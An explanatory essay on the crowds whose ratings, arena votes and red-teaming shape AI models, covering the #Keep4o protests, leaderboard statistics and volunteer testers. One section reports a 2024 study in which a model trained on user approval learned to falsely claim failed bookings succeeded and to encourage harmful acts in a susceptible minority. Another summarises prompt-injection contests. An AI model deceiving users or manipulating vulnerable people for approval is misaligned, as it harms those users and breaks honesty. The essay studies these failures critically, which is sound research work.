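OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. It had withdrawn the April update months earlier. Many users protested online under the slogan #Keep4o, and the company soon restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) says it did so after hearing from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" (subscribers to two paid plans) who wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

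Several studies have analysed the protesters' posts. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found that about 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model and 13% a dependence on it for work or other tasks. Some posts expressed both, and about two-thirds expressed neither. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) covered only the first 48 hours and found language of attachment in 78.4% of Japanese posts and 38.2% of English ones. By August 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) had sorted more than 57,000 posts by theme, and about 11% of them concerned the campaign itself. These percentages are shares of posts rather than of people, and one determined campaigner can write hundreds of posts.

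On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some business and education customers kept limited access until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. This time the company didn't reverse its decision.

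The campaigners were a vocal minority, but 0.1% probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o. As The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes, the model had come back only for paying subscribers, so most users couldn't choose it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Some former users had probably also moved to newer models that OpenAI had since made warmer. Even 0.1% of the 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that Sharma and colleagues cite for 2025 is 800,000 people.

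Whether OpenAI was right to listen to the campaigners depends on the decision. Keeping an old model as an option doesn't require majority support, since other users can ignore it. The strength of the campaigners' feelings was relevant to that decision, and a simple count of users would have missed it. Users can't as easily ignore changes to the models everyone uses, and OpenAI says the same feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. It also gave users more control over the models' tone, but this helps people who never asked for more warmth only if they change the settings.

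### What simulated users taught a model in 2024

Before these events, researchers had warned that training a chatbot on users' approval could do more than make it flattering. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly had a model talk to users played by other language models, receive the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and train on those ratings. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training.

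In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which they couldn't see. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, because users rewarded the good news. In another, users told a therapy-style chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

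All the users in those first experiments rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. Short background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and that the other 98% were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could learn to do this from other cues, even without being told that certain users were gullible.

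In most self-selected crowds, a minority this small would do little damage. If the chatbot had to give everyone the same answer, training would favour the sound one, which would please 98% of users, over the harmful one, which would please 2%. But a model that can tell the two groups apart can please both by answering them differently. Their ratings are then never averaged together, so the majority's preference for sound answers doesn't protect the minority from harmful ones.

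Safeguards worked poorly. Adding conventional safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to screen out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began steering users away from booking at all. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

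Later evidence from real users confirms parts of this. Meta's experiment showed that a model will exploit quirks in people's reactions, though the behavior it learned, saying needless goodbyes, was mild by comparison. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The GPT-4o update showed that a company can release a sycophantic model after it does well in tests and with trial users. Sharma and colleagues found that real users often reward conversations that may harm them. None of this shows that a commercial model has learned from ratings to single out susceptible people. The evidence for that behavior still comes from simulations, in which the researchers decided what the susceptible users would reward.

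### What bettors have and raters lack

Chatbot users usually rate an answer before learning whether it was any good, and they may never find out. By contrast, a trader who backed Dukakis in 1988 out of loyalty learned in November how much money that loyalty had lost. Even chatbot users who do find out may be unable to correct their ratings. Cooper and Zafiroglu noted that ChatGPT users couldn't change their feedback after submitting it, so someone who approved of legal advice and then lost the case would still count as satisfied.

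A company could check some answers by their outcomes, such as whether a program runs or a booking exists, but it has no such test for marriage advice or praise for a poem.

Rating an answer also takes only a moment, and raters face no penalty for being wrong. The trader who held up Mitt Romney's price on Intrade in 2012 lost millions of dollars, but a person who wants a chatbot to favour some opinion can press a button for free as often as the company allows. Williams and colleagues list this kind of deliberate steering among the ways feedback can go wrong. Without a penalty, people also have less reason to stay silent when they don't know the answer. A user with no medical knowledge, for example, can approve a diagnosis because it sounds confident.

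The greatest difference is that users gain nothing by correcting each other's ratings. When partisans push a contract above its true value, an unbiased trader can profit by selling it. If a million users overrate flattery, a user who notices can only give a thumbs-down to flattery in their own chats. They can't see the other ratings or bet against them. OpenAI's expert testers were in a similar position in April 2025. Some doubted the update, but they could influence the decision to release it only by persuading colleagues who had favourable numbers from users.

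Prediction markets can't solve every problem. A market on the best answer to a personal question could never pay out, because no event would settle which answer was best. The same is true of a market on who would make the better president.

### When liking an answer is the point

Han and colleagues make a strong case that ratings record preferences, so there is no fact for them to get wrong. They argue that expert annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not share the priorities of ordinary users. The aim, they say, is to serve the people who use the model, and those people's reactions are more authentic evidence of what they want. Hearts also had some relation to lasting satisfaction. When the share of hearts that new users gave on their first day was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. But people who like chatbots may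 be more inclined both to give hearts and to come back, and a harmful habit would also bring them back.

The defence works best for matters of taste. If a user prefers short answers, bullet points or a cheerful tone, that preference is exactly what the company needs to know, and no later event could prove it mistaken. If the company applies the preference only to that user's chats, it doesn't matter whether other raters are representative. A company setting the default for everyone still has to worry about who gave the ratings, and OpenAI conceded after the April update that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users.

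The defence fails when users want something they can't judge immediately. A person who asks whether a lump is dangerous wants the truth, even if a reassuring reply pleases them. Requests for advice are harder to classify. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people who hand their decisions to an AI may want to defer to it, and if so, their high ratings are not a mistake. The users who regretted sending messages the AI wrote evidently wanted something else, but others may be content to defer for years.

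In training, a company also cannot easily separate questions where people want warmth from those where accuracy matters more. The hearts that Meta's users gave came disproportionately from companionable chats, recommendations and personal writing, where warmth may be what people want. But a reward model trained on those hearts can also score answers about medicine or money, and Meta's reward model had trouble telling true answers from false ones.

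## Whose votes rank AI models in public comparisons?

People who rate answers inside a chatbot have already chosen that chatbot, so their ratings can't show whether they would have preferred a rival. Public comparison sites, or arenas, let anyone judge two models side by side. The best known opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project from the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Companies use its leaderboard to evaluate and design their models, so its visitors' tastes can influence products used by people who have never heard of the site.

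### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to the site types a prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled only A and B. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the site picks the models, and the visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Voters can't favour a company the way Iowa's traders favoured a party, unless they recognise a model by its style.

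A plain percentage of wins would flatter models that met weak opponents. Arenas therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength, π:

probability that A beats B = π(A) ÷ [π(A) + π(B)]

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A wins 60 of its 100 comparisons with B, and B wins 75 of its 100 with C. Strengths of 4.5, 3 and 1 reproduce both results, since 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 3) is 60% and 3 ÷ (3 + 1) is 75%. They also predict that A would beat C 82% of the time, even though A and C were never compared. The leaderboard shows strengths as points, much like chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, A would lead B by 70 points. A model with a 10-point lead would win only 51.4% of the time.

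This method gives each model a single strength for all voters and prompts. Suppose A beats B on 70% of coding prompts but on only 40% of other prompts. A wins 60% of the votes and ranks first if two-thirds of the prompts are about coding, but wins 46% and ranks second if only a fifth are. Visitors to an arena choose whether to come and what to ask, and either choice can reverse a ranking.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) used Arena's votes to test the assumption that each model has a single score, and found that it fails in a way linked to how similar two models' answers are. Either differences in taste between voters or the similarity itself could produce this pattern, and the votes are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

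### Who comes, and what they ask

Very little is known about LMArena's voters, because the vote data doesn't include age, occupation or country. *Search Arena* (2025), whose authors include founders of the site, warns that its data may be demographically skewed and that not all users vote. LMArena reports that it has served tens of millions of pairs of answers and collected just over three million votes, so most pairs never got a vote.

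More is known about the prompts. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 votes from April to July 2025, with prompts in more than 100 languages. Slightly more than half were in English, and the site classed about a third as hard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that is good at Russian could have climbed the rankings over that period without improving.

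Singh and colleagues also think that the visitors are disproportionately software developers. They cite a sample of 33,000 conversations in which dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Many visitors ask stock questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

Occupation affects what people ask. Scale Labs, part of a company that sells training data, found on its own comparison service that 61% of medical professionals' prompts about medicine were highly difficult, as were 51% of lawyers' prompts about law. Arena publishes separate rankings for eight occupational fields and for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. But it classifies prompts by their content rather than by who wrote them, so a student's question about a rare disease can count as medicine.

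Some visitors also vote far more than others. The longest session in LMArena's 2025 data had 118 votes. *3D Arena* (2025) describes a similar site for 3D models, where 8,096 people cast 123,243 votes, a median of eight each. The paper concludes that no small group of "super voters" dominated, but by its figures, the 3.7% of users who voted more than 50 times could have cast anywhere from 12% to about 65% of the votes.

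In 2026 Arena began collecting votes from people who hadn't come to its site to compare models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has turned 10% of ordinary chats on the site into comparisons since March, and it started counting those votes in May. The prompts in these chats are longer, harder and more often about coding. Users can still skip the vote, and voters favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies. Arena estimates both biases and removes them from the scores. In June it added a ranking of AI agents based on behaviour such as retries and file downloads, which it can record whether or not users vote. Both changes reduce self-selection among the site's users, but people who don't use the site are still left out.

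### The French government's arena

France has run a public arena called compar:IA since October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the arena had collected more than 600,000 prompts, about 89% of them in French, and 250,000 votes by February 2026. Visitors don't need an account, which encourages people to take part but leaves the organisers with no information about their age, education or profession.

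Termignon and colleagues acknowledge several possible biases. They think the site's visitors are more interested in AI than the general public is. Since the site may publish any prompt, people avoid asking about confidential work. Visitors who come to test models tend to write shorter and more artificial prompts than they would in daily use, and the site's publicity may encourage too many questions about French language and culture. Without data on voters, the team can't weight the votes to match the population, so it calls its ranking indicative and advises against using it to judge professional performance.

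Science, technology and education account for 32% of the topics on compar:IA, probably because teachers use the site in class. A national digital-skills programme was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. Pupils who use the site because a teacher told them to are not volunteers in the usual sense. Their votes make the sample less skewed toward AI enthusiasts but more skewed toward young people.

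### A model tuned for the voters

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, but it had entered a different version on LMArena, customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer and had not followed the site's policy as intended. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the version Meta had released, and promised to update its rules. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said in an interview quoted by Willison that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be "way at the top". The released version, without this tuning, ranked lower.

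The episode shows that a company can train a model to win these votes. A representative crowd might have liked the tuned version just as much, so the episode isn't evidence that the voters were unusual.

### The dispute over private testing

Later that month, Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had tested 27 unnamed model versions on the site before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose to publish only their best result. Many of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a competitor whose models were on the leaderboard. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of the analysis.

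Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions can raise a model's score through luck alone. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With the same margin, the highest-scoring of 27 identical versions would on average score about 20 points too high.

LMArena replied that the two scores were within the expected noise, and that any advantage from luck disappears as new votes come in. It put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena has the better argument on this point, because Singh and colleagues' larger estimates came from a simulation in which the gain depends on how much they assumed the versions would differ. Their summary says testing ten versions adds about 100 points, while the body of the article says testing 20 adds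 about 50.

The other advantage lasts, because if the versions really differ, a company can release the one that the arena's voters like best, and new votes from the same kind of visitors will confirm its score. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of another model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, though their margins of error also overlapped. LMArena considers such selection useful because it helps companies find their best models. That is true if its voters have the same preferences as the eventual users, but otherwise the company will have picked the version that suits the voters rather than the users.

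The two sides also argued about who gets the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. LMArena objected that "open" models appeared in 40.9% of comparisons, not 8.8%. But the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues counted models that only let people download their weights separately, and the two groups together come to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

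To test the effect of arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of it. The copy trained with none won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model on a set of 500 difficult arena prompts. The copy that got 70% of its training examples from the arena won 49.9%, but scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%. LMArena pointed out that another AI had judged the answers, so the experiment is not direct evidence about human votes. It still suggests that gains from training on arena data may not carry over to other tasks.

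Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, still lets every company privately test several unreleased versions of a model if the site has capacity, and only that company receives the results. A model tested this way carries a "preliminary" label after its release until it has enough new votes. The new votes correct for a lucky score in testing, but not for the lasting advantage of testing several versions. According to the policy, scores stay unbiased however often the site shows each model because the calculation reweights the comparisons, but this reweighting doesn't correct for who voted.

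### Two votes out of 57,477

The top of the ranking can depend on a handful of people. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for those that most affected the ranking. Removing two votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, the version originally in second place had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other.

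Upsets have a large influence on rankings because each vote changes a model's score in proportion to the gap between the result and the model's predicted chance of winning. If a model loses to an equal, its predicted chance was 50%, so the gap is 0.5. If it loses when its predicted chance was 95%, the gap is 0.95, and its score falls nearly twice as far.

The ranking could be this fragile even if the voters judged well, because Huang and colleagues deliberately looked for the votes whose removal would change it most, and the top two models were almost tied. In a ranking of basketball teams, removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the leader. A model ranking based on 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges held up much better. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, but it covered only six models.

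LMArena handles close scores by publishing margins of error and treating models with overlapping margins as tied. In July 2025 it adopted a calculation that widened the margins and produced more ties. Huang and colleagues found that a few votes could cost a model its place as sole leader even when they accounted for the margins. Readers should probably treat models ranked next to each other as equals.

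Careless or dishonest voters are a more realistic threat than missing votes. Huang and colleagues cite one study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places, and another in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million changed the top ranks. Since September 2025, the site has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. This could also exclude sincere people with unusual tastes.

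### Tastes that most voters share

A model can also rank higher by appealing to a taste that nearly everyone shares, and recruiting different voters wouldn't prevent this. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that might sway judges: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of reward models and AI systems acting as judges.

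Both people and reward models usually rated lists higher. The reward models scored the list higher in 89.5% of pairs, and their choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15%, so the majority must have preferred the list in roughly three-quarters of pairs or more. In a sample of the human judgments used to train those reward models, people picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none.

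AI models favored the other features more than people did. Across all five, exaggerating a feature made people slightly less likely to choose an answer (a correlation of −0.12) and reward models more likely (+0.36). People chose the flattering answer about half the time, while AI judges chose it 75–85% of the time. But the answers flattered opinions that the researchers had generated, not the human judges' own. Arena visitors write their own prompts, so they may be easier to flatter.

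LMArena adjusts for some of these tastes with what it calls style control, which adds length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry calculation:

odds that A wins = [π(A) ÷ π(B)] × effect of A's extra length × effect of A's extra formatting

Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If A's answers are longer by an amount that usually multiplies the odds by 1.35, dividing by 1.35 leaves odds of 1.11 to 1, or an adjusted win rate of about 53%. The site can estimate the usual effect of length from the answers and votes, without knowing anything about the voters.

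The adjustment removes the average reward for length, including any part voters gave for useful detail. It also assumes that length affects every voter in the same way. In August 2025 LMArena stopped applying it by default to models that search the web, because style had different effects there. *Search Arena* had found that people often favoured answers with more citations, regardless of the quality of the sources. Adjusting for style also cannot make voters check facts, and *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) lists weak control over accuracy, honesty and safety among the most serious criticisms of preference rankings.

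### When other people do the rating

Companies that recruit raters can decide who takes part. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT released in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and screened them partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers. To test whether the results depended on those individuals, it split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the contractors they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The drop was small, but all five groups came from the same small pool, so the test couldn't show what a different population would have preferred.

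The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, covered a much wider group of 1,500 people from 75 countries, who talked to 21 models. When Kirk's team ranked the models using only participants from one region, some models moved by several places. But participants wrote their own prompts, so these differences could reflect what people asked as well as what they liked.

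*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compared how about thirty models ranked within each group of raters with how they ranked among all raters. It used data from HUMAINE, a project that recruited raters in the United States and Britain and recorded who they were.

| Raters grouped by | Average change in a model's rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
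| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older raters and came first among them in both countries. Part of any such change in rank is due to chance, because each group casts fewer votes than the whole crowd. An arena that attracts mainly young adults could still rank models a few places too high or too low, which matters a great deal at the top but little for telling strong models from weak ones.

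Arena can't repeat this test without knowing its voters' ages. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) divided Arena's votes by prompt language and found substantial disagreement between groups about which of two models was better. The disagreement could again reflect differences in the voters' tastes or in how well the models handle each language.

All these comparisons may understate how much people disagree, because raters can choose only between the answers they are shown. In 2025 Meta released Community Alignment, a set of nearly 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. In a related survey of 15,000 people, Meta's researchers found that preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models did. If half the voters want a blunt answer and half want a diplomatic one, but both models give diplomatic answers, voters will choose for some other reason, and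 the two halves may appear to agree.

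## Who volunteers to look for AI failures, and what do they miss?

A model can top a leaderboard even if one in 10,000 of its answers recommends a lethal dose of a medicine, because such a rare fault loses it hardly any votes. Companies and governments look for such faults through red teaming, in which people try to make an AI system do something harmful or faulty. The organiser pools the testers' findings into one list, so a crowd of testers errs differently from a crowd of voters.

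### One finder is enough

Unlike a vote, a pooled list needs only one person to notice a problem. A failure stays off the list only if every tester misses it, so if the testers work independently,

chance of a find = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the first tester's chance of finding the failure, p₂ the second tester's, and so on. Suppose 100 testers each have a 5% chance. The probability that they all miss is 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.6%, so they find the failure with a probability of 99.4%.

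Now suppose only speakers of a certain language can come across the failure. If ten of the 100 testers speak it, the probability falls to 40%. If none do, the probability is zero, and adding a million testers who don't speak the language wouldn't change that.

The formula also shows why specialists help. In the table, a pair of testers looks for two failures, A and B, and every tester's chance of finding a failure averages 50% across the two. A specialist has a 90% chance of finding one and a 10% chance of finding the other.

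| Pair of testers | Finds A | Finds B | Finds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two generalists | 75% | 75% | 56% |
| One specialist in A, one in B | 91% | 91% | 83% |
| Two specialists in A | 99% | 19% | 19% |

Two specialists with different strengths do best, and two with the same strength do worst. What helps here is cognitive diversity.

Real testers are rarely independent. If all 100 testers learned from the same guide, and there is a one-in-five chance that the guide omits the relevant topic, the chance that at least one of them finds the failure can't be much above 80%.

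### The crowdworkers of 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic study, describes its testers in unusual detail. The researchers recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations in which they tried to make a chatbot behave badly. Together they made 38,961 attempts.

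About 50 people made roughly 80% of those attempts, an average of some 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. The list of finds therefore mostly contains what this small group thought of trying.

Only 115 of the testers completed a demographic survey. About two-thirds had a degree, roughly twice the share among American adults. Nobody was under 25, and 94 described themselves as white. One person chose "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish", though nearly a fifth of Americans are Hispanic. Judging by the totals, people could choose only one category, so some Hispanic testers may have chosen "white". The survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether different groups found different failures.

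Testers chose their own topics, and the instructions encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material. In a sample of 1,000 attempts, discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common topics, while child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were rarer. Testers may have avoided the subjects they found most distressing. Payment per task also encouraged repetition, and some testers reused one template with different words filled in.

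The crowd missed at least two kinds of attack. The models were trained partly on computer code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to get harmful programs from them. Anthropic's own staff also found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the crowd's data. The study's comparisons between types of model were more reliable, since they hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the most prolific and most skilled testers.

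### Who enters the contests

Public red teaming reached a wide audience in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, where visitors spent three days testing eight models from leading AI companies. Any visitor could take part, but the testers were all people who had chosen to attend a hackers' convention.

Contests have since grown, and some now offer large prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025 by Gray Swan, a security company, with sponsorship from the British government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their own rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. They succeeded more than 62,000 times. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed, and being the first to break a model. Although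 rewarding the first success encourages people to look where others haven't, prizes for the total also reward them for repeating what already works.

A later Gray Swan contest drew 464 people and offered $40,000. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 8,648 successful attacks, most of them probably from a small number of skilled participants. The researchers looked for attacks that worked on several models and tasks with almost no changes, and found five groups. Four of these groups came from one person each. The organisers hid the models' names and varied the order in which people saw the models, so testers couldn't target a company they disliked. Most models had between 130 and 160 testers.

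Volunteers select themselves again after they register. In September 2025 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report software faults), held a ten-day contest with the security-training company Hack The Box. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered but only 217 took an active part. About 98% of those 217 solved the introductory task and 34% solved the last one.

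Some organisers also select among the volunteers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people to test a new safeguard, most of whom had applied through a page on its website. One of Anthropic's models graded the applicants' answers for effort, skill and ethics, and the company admitted the applicants with the highest scores. This is a sensible way to find capable attackers, but it favours people who describe their work in ways the model scores highly.

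Governments have tried to recruit more widely. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an online exercise that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran in late 2024 with NIST, the American standards agency. Any US resident could apply. The organisers particularly invited people with varied expertise, such as AI researchers, security professionals, data scientists, ethicists, lawyers, software engineers and policymakers, but nearly all of these are office professionals. Singapore's government targeted a particular gap more deliberately, with an exercise on cultural bias that covered nine countries and languages.

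Some exercises rely mainly on people other than security specialists. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists nine earlier manual tests that used subject-matter experts, four that used expert red-teamers and two that used crowdworkers.

### What testers try and what users run into

The makeup of a crowd matters mainly if different crowds look for failures in different places. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, compared the topics of conversations from Anthropic's crowdworkers, the DEF CON visitors and testers recruited for the study. It also included conversations in which ordinary users of a chatbot had flagged its behaviour as undesirable. A program sorted roughly 15,000 conversations into 20 groups by meaning, and reviewers labelled the groups. The table gives shares calculated from the study's counts.

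| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |
| Images and software | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13% |

The last two topics made up 44% of the conversations users flagged, but less than 2% of those in any of the testers' groups. People who sign up to attack a chatbot may never ask the ordinary questions that get other users bad advice.

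Differences in who took part explain only part of this. The exercises gave different instructions, and the STAR testers focused on bias because the researchers had told them to. The models also differed, and STAR's testers couldn't upload files. The users who flagged answers were volunteers too, with the same biases as other people who press feedback buttons. Still, the comparison suggests that a large red-teaming exercise doesn't cover everything that goes wrong in everyday use.

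### Inside the professional teams

Many red-teamers do the work as part of a job or a degree, which removes some self-selection, but certain kinds of people are still in short supply. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites research finding that most employees who do this work have limited knowledge of language, culture, history, law and ethics.

In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people in eight countries who create or reuse collections of test prompts. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. None had worked on red teaming with experts from other fields, although some said they would welcome it. Nineteen tested only single questions and answers, so they would miss harm that builds up over a long conversation.

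Few of the people looking for failures had asked whom a failure might harm. They usually pictured a generic user and didn't think specifically about teenagers or older people. One team collecting social stigmas kept only those that looked reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. This would have excluded a stigma that matters only in another country before anyone tested a model for it.

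In companies, managers can narrow the search further. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China, only two of them women, who did red teaming or closely related work. One tested a government chatbot against a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms. Another checked a social media company's automatic comments for keywords on a list from managers. Even an imaginative tester who works from such a list can find only the failures that somebody has already thought of.

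One person can be enough to find a flaw, but it also has to reach the list, and that happens only if the organisation is willing to hear from that person. One tester described getting into the back end of a weather-forecasting system and exposing a flaw that the defenders couldn't fix, after which managers ordered the testers to stop. Another said that his boss had hinted, on the fifth day of testing, that the defending team should win. Testing usually happened after the product was finished, when a serious find could delay the release.

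The two interview studies are small, and their participants chose to be interviewed. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 people from industry, and only three agreed to talk. Ren and colleagues found some participants through others. The studies show how gaps can arise but not how common each cause is.

### Finding a failure and judging it

After a tester reports something, somebody must decide whether it counts as a failure. Under the pooled rule, one tester is enough to find a failure, but judging it is often left to a vote or one person's opinion, so an underrepresented group can still be outvoted. Suppose an answer contains an insult that only members of the insulted group recognise, and they make up 10% of a large pool of judges. If three judges drawn at random decide by majority, the insult is listed as a failure only when at least two of them belong to the group. This has a 2.8%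 chance of happening, however many testers reported the insult.

Weidinger and colleagues tested how much it matters whether testers and judges belong to the group that a conversation is about. In January 2024, 225 testers, all living in the United States, held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. Each tester received computer-generated instructions specifying a rule to make the chatbot break. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group defined by race, gender or both. About half of these attempts came from members of the named group. The judges usually belonged to the group too, but the researchers also collected ratings from outsiders for comparison.

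| Measure | Members of the group | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Testers: attempts that broke the intended rule | 26% | 29% |
| Testers: attempts that broke any rule | 41% | 35% |
| Judges: conversations rated as hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Judges: conversations rated as stereotyping | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference on hate speech was statistically significant, so matching affected how people judged hate speech. Its effect on finding failures remains unproven.

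The size of the judging effect is uncertain because the study's figures conflict. For the two rules together, its main table gives 45% for members and 39% for outsiders, but its text gives 30% for outsiders. The 39% can't be a simple average of the outsiders' rates for the two rules either, since both were 41%. Weidinger and colleagues also found that the groups differed in what they objected to, as well as in how strict they were. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

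The study compared only how often testers succeeded, so their demographics may still affect which failures they find. Two people can succeed equally often and find entirely different failures. The instructions also told everyone which group and rule to target. In an open exercise, people outside that group might not have thought of it. The researchers also couldn't recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they wanted.

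Weidinger and colleagues cite other evidence that race, gender and region influence how people judge objectionable or adversarial content, including DICES, a dataset on diversity in safety ratings that Lora Aroyo and others published in 2023. Like STAR's result on hate speech, this evidence concerns whether people recognise a failure once they see it, not whether they would have found it.

People disagree widely even without any matching. In Anthropic's 2022 study, three reviewers read each of 1,000 attempts and rated its success. Agreement between the reviewers and the original tester was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Testers also picked the more harmful of two answers at every turn, without being given a definition of harm, and Anthropic trained a reward model on many of these choices. If the 50 or so prolific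 workers supplied most of those choices too, the reward model mainly reflects their idea of harm.

Automatic judges don't remove the disagreement. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 articles on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then applied eight automatic judges from this literature to the same answers by two models, and one researcher labelled 1,040 of the answers by hand. All eight judges agreed on 89% of these, but they disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers the researcher had labelled harmful.

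One judge rated the first model as more vulnerable (4.4% versus 1.9%), although that gap could be chance. Another rated the second as more vulnerable (7.7% versus 3.5%), partly because that judge flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The researcher's labels showed almost no difference between the models. Those labels are one person's opinion, and Wan and colleagues admit that someone who can judge code may not be able to judge a false claim about an unfamiliar country.

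### Does skill make representativeness unnecessary?

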